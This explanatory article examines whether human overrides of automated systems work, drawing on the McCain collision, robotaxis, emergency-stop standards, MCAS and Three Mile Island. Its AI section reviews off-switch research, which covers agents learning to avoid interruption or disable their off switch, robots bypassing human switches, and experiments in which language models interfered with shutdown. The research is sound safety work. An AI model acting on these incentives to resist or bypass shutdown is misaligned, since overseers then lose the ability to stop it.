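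Plenty of evidence supports the emphasis on training. The chief petty officer responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour of instruction. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that the lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24.

Written instructions would not have helped much either. ProPublica built a digital replica of the consoles and found that the Navy's manual did not fully explain how to split steering and speed in backup mode. The manual also did not mention the button for linking the throttles.

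Miller and colleagues call the navigation system's role critical, but a Navy spokesman told them it had not played a major role. They disagree partly about what counts as a design problem and what counts as a training problem. A crew needs more training when the display makes it hard to see who is steering, but the McCain's crew had such a display and only an hour's instruction.

After surveying its crews, the Navy decided in 2019 to put physical throttles back on these destroyers. According to USNI News (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the programme, called the helm controls "overly complex" and said the fleet's most common request was for usable throttles. He said the screens were there because no particular specification covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had a lot of say in it and wanted to include new technology.

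Physical throttles would have addressed only part of what went wrong. A sailor can see when two levers are in different positions, and can feel the difference in the dark, so the lee helmsman would probably have noticed that the shafts did not match. But levers would not have solved the steering problem. The helmsman already had a physical wheel, which turned normally but had no effect because another station was in control. He needed an unmistakable display of which station was steering, or a mode that prevented anyone from taking over the steering without a second person's agreement. The NTSB therefore recommended that these ships use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency.

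Backup manual mode also shows that the easier an override is to use, the easier it is to trigger by accident. If a ship is on fire, a sailor at the stern should be able to take over steering without waiting for the bridge to reply. But when the bridge is intact and traffic is heavy, a second confirmation takes only a few seconds. Requiring one would probably have prevented the McCain's sequence of errors.

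### Buttons and touchscreens in cars

Drivers face a milder version of the same trade-off. *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars*, published by the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare in 2022, reports how long drivers took to perform simple tasks at 110 km/h, including switching on the heated seat and the defroster, tuning the radio and dimming the instruments. In a 2005 Volvo V70 with ordinary buttons, the driver finished in 10 seconds, while the car travelled 306 metres. In the slowest of the eleven modern cars, an MG Marvel R, the driver took 44.9 seconds, while the car travelled 1,372 metres.

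In the same test, drivers finished the tasks in less than 14 seconds in some touchscreen cars, including the inexpensive Dacia Sandero, so a well-organised screen can come close to buttons. The test was small and did not measure crashes, and most of its tasks can wait until the driver has time. Its results are more relevant to controls the driver needs immediately, such as the wipers when a lorry throws water over the windscreen.

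Since January 2026, Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, has rewarded physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, wipers, horn and emergency call. Manufacturers can still put the radio on a screen without losing these points. Euro NCAP cannot ban a design, but a five-star rating helps to sell cars. Popa notes that Europe is also relying on the 2026 ratings, rather than a law, to deal with doors that will not open after a crash.

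A short list of this kind seems better than a general return to buttons, because a panel with a separate switch for every function would make each switch harder to find. The McCain's crew needed to see quickly who was steering and whether the throttles matched, and they needed a control to take back the steering, but the screens also displayed dozens of other things.

### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

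Some manufacturers have removed the driving controls altogether. Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds a robotaxi with two rows of seats facing each other and no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo, the largest American operator, has kept the steering wheel in its robotaxis but does not allow passengers to use it, which leaves them in much the same position as passengers in a Zoox.

Passengers can still use a screen or an app to ask the car to end the trip, but the software chooses where and when to stop. They can also talk to the company's support staff. These options are enough for someone who feels ill or has got into the wrong car, but much less useful to someone who sees a flooded road fifty metres ahead. That passenger cannot steer round the water or brake, and the car would reach it before they could explain the problem to support staff.

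Remote staff usually cannot drive the car either. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how a car in a confusing situation sends a person a question, such as which lane is open, and uses the answer alongside other information. The software still controls the steering and brakes. This avoids driving over a mobile network that may be slow or drop out, but it mostly relies on the software to detect that it needs help, so mistakes it makes with high confidence can again go unreported.

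Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Their software could handle a dark traffic light, but it often sent requests for confirmation, and the number of requests caused delays. Suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. They can clear 20 requests within a minute, but if 300 cars send requests at the same moment, the last car waits about 15 minutes and holds up the traffic behind it. Any shared remote service has this weakness, which having a human driver in each car would avoid.

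People outside a driverless car have the fewest ways to intervene. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Nobody was inside to keep the brake pressed, and bystanders had no control they could use to stop it.

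Police officers and firefighters who need to move a driverless car can telephone its operator. If the car has a steering wheel, they can also switch off the automated driving and move it themselves. Otherwise, they need the operator's help or a tow truck. To compensate partly for the missing controls, a 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, requires operators of driverless cars to provide a voice link in the vehicle and an emergency telephone line from July 2026. When officials order cars out of an area, the operator has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave.

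Federal rules have mainly dealt with whether vehicles without manual controls are allowed. American safety standards were written for cars with a driver, and in 2022 NHTSA revised its crash-protection standards so that vehicles without manual controls could meet them. Zoox still needed an exemption from other standards, which the agency granted in August 2025 for demonstration vehicles. The 2022 revision covers how well a vehicle protects people in a crash and does not specify what those people should be able to do before one.

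On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets.

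The patrol cars matter more here than the construction site. Any driver understands a row of police cars holding back traffic as a command, and officers need no app or telephone number to give it. If the software does not treat it as a command, the officers have lost their normal means of intervention, and a two-minute deadline is of little use to them at freeway speed. But the state could stop all of Waymo's freeway driving with one decision, which it could never do with human drivers who make the same mistake. Removing the controls from the car shifted power from the people nearest it to the company and its regulator.

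Defenders of these vehicles reply, with good reason, that people with controls also cause harm. On the McCain, the order to slow down made the turn sharper, and a sailor trying to help took the steering from the one who had just gained it. Drivers also fall asleep, drink and look at their phones. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company did the analysis itself, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference over that many miles.

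The figure is good evidence for automated driving but weaker evidence for removing the controls, because it comes from cars that still had steering wheels. It also provides little information about the rare occasions when someone had a good reason to intervene and could not.

The reply is most convincing for steering. A passenger who grabs the wheel at 100 km/h can kill several people, and few passengers will be paying enough attention to steer better than the software. It is less convincing for stopping, since an unnecessary stop on a quiet street delays the trip by a minute or two. But an abrupt stop in a freeway lane is dangerous, so even if passengers have a stop button, the software may still have to choose where to stop.

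## Whether the override takes effect

Using a control only sends a command. Suppose the owner of the self-setting heating uses a phone to request 21 degrees. The request may go to the manufacturer's server, back to a hub in the house, then to the thermostat and finally to a relay that fires the boiler. At each stage, a device has to receive the message, verify that the sender is authorized, and rank it against other instructions. The boiler then has to light, and a report has to travel back before the phone can show that it has.

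An override command may never reach the machine. It may work for a few seconds, until the software repeats the action the person has just reversed. It may also fail while the display shows that it succeeded. Makers of industrial machinery have detailed rules against all these failures.

### Emergency stops

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop, and that the stop always be available and override every other function in every operating mode. The only limit is that it must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After a worker presses the button, the stop must hold until somebody deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may work, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. The red buttons on the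 McCain did not hold this way, because a press at one station could undo a press at another.

The standard also requires a design that lets workers press the emergency stop without first considering the consequences. The designer therefore has to make sure that stopping creates no new hazard. For example, a magnetic chuck grips a piece of metal while a machine works on it. If the emergency stop cut power to the magnet while the metal was still spinning, the piece could fly off. ISO therefore notes that chucks and brakes may have to keep working after the stop.

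A separate standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways of stopping.

| Stop category | What happens to the motors | What happens to their power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They coast or drop to a halt | It goes off immediately |
| 1 | They brake under control | It goes off once they have stopped |
| 2 | They brake under control | It stays on |

The sensor manufacturer wenglor says in *Stop Category* that stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a software fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again. The trade magazine Control Design associates emergency stops with category 1 alone, but Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, bases the choice on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

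The choice between categories 0 and 1 is a trade-off between stopping quickly and relying on fewer parts. A heavy drum might coast for 40 seconds without power, while its motor could brake it in four. Category 1 would then end the danger ten times sooner, provided that the motor and its controller work properly for those four seconds. Category 0 is slower but depends on almost nothing working, which matters if the controller has failed.

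### Wireless and on-screen stops

Designers can wire a stop button so that a cut cable also stops the machine. A radio link needs an equivalent, because the remote control may be out of range or have a flat battery when the worker presses stop. *Safety of machinery* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for wireless machine controls, distinguishes two kinds of stop. In an *active stop*, the remote sends a stop signal. In a *passive stop*, the machine stops because it no longer receives any valid signal. A worker can cause a passive stop by switching off the remote's transmitter or, on some models, removing the battery.

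When the signal returns, it must not restart anything dangerous. Suppose a worker drops a crane's remote, the lever jams in the forward position and the battery falls out. If the crane responded to the lever as soon as somebody put the battery back, it would lurch forward. The standard therefore requires the receiver to ignore commands for hazardous movement until it has received a message containing none. The worker then has to restart the movement deliberately, for example by releasing the lever and pushing it again.

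The remote must also show when it is transmitting, but IEC only recommends an indication that the machine is receiving. The one light required on every remote therefore confirms only that the remote sent the signal.

Passive stops suit a crane, which can usually halt without harm, though it loses some working time with every burst of interference. They suit other systems less well. If a house turned off its heating whenever it lost contact with a server, a long outage in January could freeze the pipes.

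A stop button on a touchscreen is useful as an extra control, but it is a poor replacement for a physical one whose circuit bypasses the software. Physical emergency buttons latch, staying down after a press, so anybody can see that a stop is in force. An on-screen button exists only while the software draws it, and the screen may be showing another page or may have frozen along with the program that somebody wants to stop. The software also has to keep the stop in force, even through a restart.

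### Commands that never arrive

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, disrupted websites, apps and household devices for about 15 hours. It began in data centres in northern Virginia, when two automated processes that maintained a database's internet address records interfered with each other and left one record empty. Other programs could no longer find the database. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to restore it by hand.

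In many homes, devices that had power and a working Wi-Fi connection stopped responding. Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers failed for some users. Eight Sleep sells a mattress cover that heats and cools a bed, and a base that can raise the sleeper's head. The company's app sent commands through the cloud and had no offline mode. Some owners reported that they could not turn down the heat or lower a raised base, even with their phone within a metre of the bed.

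Users could still unplug the bed, which amounts to a category 0 stop, but that would end the heating and leave the base raised. The company's chief executive apologised, and within days Eight Sleep added a way to control the bed over Bluetooth, which needs no server.

Outages of this size are rare, but long routes have many smaller ones. If a command has to pass through five services in turn, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the whole route works about 99.5% of the time and is down for roughly 44 hours a year. A direct link between phone and bed removes most of those services from the route. Such a link seems worth including in any device that can heat, lock or move something, because it costs little and the owner is usually nearby. The device can then carry on as before when it loses its connection to the server, and still respond to commands from the person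 in the room.

### Commands that do not last

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had an override that worked, but only for a few seconds. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, if it calculated that the nose was too high. The original version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a false high reading made MCAS push the nose down in level flight.

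A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back. But five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS could act again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If a pilot reversed only two degrees each time, five rounds would leave the stabiliser 2.5 degrees further down than at the start, even though each of the pilot's commands had worked.

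On 29 October 2018, the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered MCAS's automatic nose-down commands more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but MCAS bypassed that cutout. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

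The cockpit did have two cutout switches, beside the throttles, that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor until somebody switched it back on. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the evening before and landed safely. But the switches also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser, leaving only a hand wheel. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the crew used the switches and then could not turn the wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They evidently restored the electric power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

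The thumb switch lacked the lasting effect that ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop. The cutout switches had a lasting effect but also disabled a control that the pilots needed. An aircraft in flight also can't be made safe by stopping it, as a machine on the ground can, so the remedy had to be a limit on how far and how often the software could act. Boeing's revised version, which US regulators approved in November 2020, compares two sensors and activates only once for each event. Pilots can counter it with the control column alone.

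### Displays that show the command

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve opened early on 28 March 1979 to release excess pressure from the reactor's cooling system. When the pressure fell, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but the valve stuck open. Its indicator light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. But the light was connected to the signal and not to the valve, so it showed only that the signal had been sent.

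As cooling water escaped, the instruments also indicated a high water level in one part of the system, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, which made the shortage worse. Someone closed a second valve on the same pipe about two hours and twenty minutes after the first had opened. By then the core had suffered severe damage, and roughly half of it melted.

Other evidence indicated that the valve was open. The pipe beyond it was hot, but the valve had leaked for some time before the accident, so the operators expected high readings. Pressure was also rising in the tank that collected the water, but its gauge was behind the main control panels. The plant's slow printer and crowded alarms made these signs harder to put together. An unlit indicator light that seemed to show the valve was closed probably did more harm than having no light at all, which would have given the operators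 a reason to look elsewhere.

US regulators later required plants to install direct indicators of whether relief valves were open. The same principle applies to a phone app that controls heating. If the app displays "21°" as soon as the owner asks for 21 degrees, it is displaying the request. To confirm the effect, it needs a reading from the room, or at least from the boiler. Until that reading arrives, it should show the command as pending.

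### Agents that learn from interruptions

A program that learns from experience may behave differently after being stopped repeatedly, whereas a drill does not. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. If stops reduce its reward, the agent may learn to avoid them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches off the robot and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. The average reward for working outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. By trying to keep the robot dry, its owner has taught it to neglect the more important job. In another setting, the same process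 could teach an agent to disable the button that switches it off.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When a person presses the button, the agent follows a substitute rule, such as "stop moving", and then returns to its own. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite any interruptions during learning, its own rule tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

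Two standard learning methods differ on this point. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each step they update it with the formula

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next action)

where α sets the speed of learning and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In Q-learning, "next action" means the best one available, whether or not the agent takes it. In Sarsa, it means the action that the agent actually takes, which includes any action that a person has forced on it.

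The proof that Sarsa fails gives an agent two routes, with the discount factor γ set to 0.5. If the agent stays where it is, it earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, or 1.8 in total. The second route earns 1 at every step and is worth 2, but it passes through a place where a person may force an action that earns nothing. If that happens at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value, so the agent stays where nobody will interrupt it. Q-learning still values the second route at 2, because its formula uses the best next action even when an interruption has prevented it. To fix Sarsa, it is enough to replace the forced action in its formula with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

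The guarantee depends on letting the button fail some of the time, because an agent that people always stop at the same point can never learn what lies beyond it. The chance that a press takes effect must approach 100% but may start well below it. Under one permitted schedule, a press fails 10% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 1% of the time after 10,000. Designers can choose a schedule with fewer failures, but the agent then learns more slowly, and any such schedule still conflicts with the ISO 13850 requirement that a stop be operational at all times. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance could rise faster.

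They also assume that the designers have given the agent the right rewards, and they do not know whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. One doubtful case they name is policy search, a family that includes methods developers now commonly use to train language models. The problem grows with several agents, because one may learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to such groups.

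### The off-switch game

An agent that plans ahead could work out that being stopped would keep it from its goal, even if it had never been stopped before. In experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a planning agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In one game, a robot wants what is best for a particular human but is unsure whether the human would like an action it is considering. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

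Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Waiting gains 3 over acting at once because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

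The result assumes that the switch works. Let q be the probability that it does. A good action still goes ahead and contributes 7. A bad one goes ahead only if the switch fails, which costs 0.3 × 10 × (1 − q). Deferring is then worth

7 − 3(1 − q) = 4 + 3q

The extension to q, including the variations below, is this reference's own calculation and does not come from *The Off-Switch Game*.

| Chance that the switch works (q) | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring |
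|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to defer therefore depends on a working interface. If the switch doesn't work, the robot gains nothing by waiting, and if waiting reduces its payoff at all, it does better by going ahead. If the delay reduces the payoff by 1, deferring is worth 3 + 3q, which exceeds 4 only if q is above one third. In practice, q is the probability that all five steps succeed, from noticing the plan to having the command take effect. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, q is only about 59%.

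So far, silence from the human has meant that the action goes ahead. Suppose instead that silence means no, as in a passive stop, and that the human's approval gets through with probability q. Bad actions never happen, but good ones happen only when the approval arrives, so deferring is worth 7q. This beats acting at once only if q is above 4/7 (about 57%). A fail-safe link protects people better as long as the robot uses it, but if the link is unreliable, this robot has a stronger reason to bypass it than if silence meant yes. Designers who want the protection of a passive stop must also make the link either reliable or impossible to bypass.

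### Mistaken humans and certain machines

The human in the original game knows which actions are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that real people make mistakes. In their example, an autonomous car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

In the numerical example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 30%. The robot's best guess, that the action is good, is wrong 30% of the time, so the robot gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs more often than that. Errors caused by false information count too. Bad displays therefore weaken the incentive to defer both by making commands less likely to work and by making the commands themselves worse.

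If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, even a slight chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's signals as the robot's evidence about what the human wants. It also finds that, with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

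*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, the possibility of an override lowers its expected success at almost any goal. Clark argues that a goal of promoting human welfare would rule out destroying humanity, but the agent could still arrange matters so that people kept their veto and never used it. The argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength, and Clark accepts that it is contested how common such agents are. Still, it gives a reason to test whether people can use an override in practice, as well as whether the button is still there.

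### When each side knows something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the older or the newer type, but the person does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

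| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their average payoff over the four cases is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's aims.

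This is because the person can infer which type of code the assistant has if it asks only about newer code. Asking every time would prevent that inference.

An assistant may ask a person fewer questions when the person is better informed. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant in which there are versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant's best policy is always to ask. When the person sees the whole number, the best policy is to run one of the two code types without asking and to ask about the other, because the person can now make finer decisions about that type. Giving the assistant a richer but still limited way to send messages can also reduce how often it asks.

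However, if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, it can defer every time without any loss. A summary screen may therefore not restore the human's role, even though a complete report would. In practice, a complete report may be too long for anyone to read, and a person reading it might miss the line that matters.

These results are less alarming than they may sound because, by construction, the assistant bypasses the person only when that produces more of what the person values, as the model measures it. The danger is that a payoff table may leave out things people care about, including being asked. Garber and colleagues do not know how often cases like their examples occur in real life.

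### A wrong model of human goals

All versions of the game so far assume that the machine's model of human goals is sound, even if incomplete. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when it contains a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game.)

Carey's system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error has turned the −50 into +54. The faulty system is still uncertain what the risky action is worth, but it scores the two possibilities as 2 and 54, both better than 1. It therefore has no reason to obey a shutdown command, and takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The disaster occurs in 5% of all cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which makes using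 the system worse than having none.

The system is uncertain, as the off-switch game requires, but about the wrong thing. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". This seems right, because people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong inside the machine, and the same fault could affect the machine's incentive to respect the switch.

Designers can instead build in obedience, so that a shutdown command takes effect whatever the system calculates. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any system that begins the risky one. The outcome is worth 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, so the expected value is 0.9.

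But the built-in rule works only if the system reaches a point where the human can give the command. If another route to the risky action avoids that point, the faulty system takes it. Carey tried rewarding the system for shutting down. When the reward was large, even a system that was working correctly shut itself down. When the reward equaled what the system expected to gain by continuing, it accepted shutdown if the other route had any disadvantage, but took that route if it brought even a trivial benefit.

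Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module that enforces shutdown than on a flawless model of everything people value. The relay that cuts the power to a saw is such a module, and it is enough because a saw cannot look for another source of power. A system that can plan might look for one, so its designers also have to prevent it from tampering with the module or bypassing it.

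## Time to take over and readiness to do so

Even an override that always works is useless if it comes too late. The steps of an intervention, from noticing the problem to the system's response, all have to fit into the time T between the first sign of trouble and the harm:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(find) + t(act) + t(respond) < T

Suppose T, the time available to intervene, is 10 seconds. A supervisor takes two seconds to notice the problem and three to understand it, and the system takes one second to respond. Finding and using a familiar control takes one more second, for a total of seven. If the control is unfamiliar, finding and using it takes six seconds, and the total of 12 is too late. A better alarm would not be enough, because a supervisor who noticed the problem instantly would still need the full 10 seconds.

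The sum is a simplification because steps can overlap or be shortened. A driver can move a foot to the brake while still working out what is wrong, and an emergency stop lets a worker act with little understanding of the problem. Designers can also lengthen T, the time available, through sensors that detect trouble earlier, lower speeds, or slow-motion feedback.

The times on the left also depend on what the person was doing beforehand. They tend to be longer when the person has been supervising a system that rarely needs help.

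### Why supervisors lose readiness

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is mainly about industrial plants whose operators had moved from running a process to watching a computer run it. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they can't automate. These are usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and both are hard for someone who has only been watching.

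However motivated they are, people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so they become worse at noticing problems. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to detect the problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

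Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) cites a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the loss, so the crew did not realise how serious it was until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

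Operators need time to understand a process because their picture of it includes predictions and past decisions as well as current readings. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must respond to an alarm within seconds has to act on very little information.

Operators who take over may act less well because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots in both directions. After months of only monitoring, the experienced operator may overshoot too, and may then be unable to tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault or because of their own corrections. By the time an operator has to take over, the process is probably already behaving abnormally and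 needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training has to cover general strategies as well as specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because they give their operators the least practice.

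### Experiments on people out of the loop

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested part of this account in an experiment on navigation decisions. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that uses stored knowledge to recommend or make a choice, and how much control they kept varied by condition. The program then failed, and they had to decide without it.

Endsley and Kiris measured *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It was lower under full automation, and low awareness went with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021) notes in a review of flight-deck automation that intermediate levels of automation could make up for the loss of awareness. If passivity is the cause,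 supervisors need to keep making some of the decisions, and telling them to watch the screen more closely will not help much. Merely accepting or rejecting a computer's proposals is also fairly passive, even before approval fatigue sets in.

Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation, which assigned monitoring, planning, choosing and carrying out actions to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen. In some trials the automation cut out three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. The students eliminated the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan.

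Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that having automation carry out actions improved performance in normal operation but worsened recovery when the automation failed. *User Centered Design (VII)* cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies, in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload but also reduced situation awareness and manual skill.

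Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers can rely on such results. They study complex process control in realistic simulators, and report that over twenty years, human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how well people perform there. Their finding is a good reason not to choose a level of automation based on an experiment with students and coloured boxes. It weakens Bainbridge's argument much less, since that argument rests only on the premise that people get worse at things they have stopped doing.

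Surprise adds to the delay. NASA training slides describe the response to an automated system's first failure as particularly poor, because the failure is totally unexpected. Many supervisors of reliable systems will only ever face a first failure.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover delays most thoroughly in cars. In a *takeover*, control passes from an automated system to a person during operation. In partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. In conditional automation (level 3), the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals.

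*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from the warning, or from the event on the road if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but condition averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

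Comparisons within the same study give the best evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
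| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover that the driver could anticipate | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, type of warning and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of a handheld device is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues found it with all three of their statistical methods. Since moving the arms from a phone to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and processing the warning, they recommend against using handheld devices when a driver may have to take over urgently.

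Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time because they do not need to hurry. In urgent situations, with eight seconds or less before a collision, they took 2.25 seconds on average, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. A short takeover time can mean that the driver was rushed, and several studies found that rushed drivers braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers enough time, for example by using sensors with a longer range, rather than aim for the shortest average takeover time.

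Averages also hide the drivers who are most likely to crash. Response times are usually skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a few very slow ones. Suppose the times follow a lognormal curve, a common model for skewed data, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. About one driver in a hundred would need more than 7 seconds, and one in a thousand about 10 seconds or more. The real tail may be longer, because the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Nearly all the studies also took place in simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

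In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles and argue that no fixed takeover time suits every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. More time helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

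The proposal is sensible for ordinary differences, such as whether the driver is holding a phone or traffic is heavy. It is less reassuring about the rare driver who needs 15 seconds to take over. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their analysis because few studies had recorded it, and a prediction that ignores drowsiness will be most wrong about the drivers in greatest danger.

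### Touching the wheel and regaining control

Liang and colleagues point out that researchers have used two different endpoints for takeover time. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. The time to get the hands back on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that hands over control as soon as the driver's hands are on the wheel may therefore give it to someone who does not yet know what is happening.

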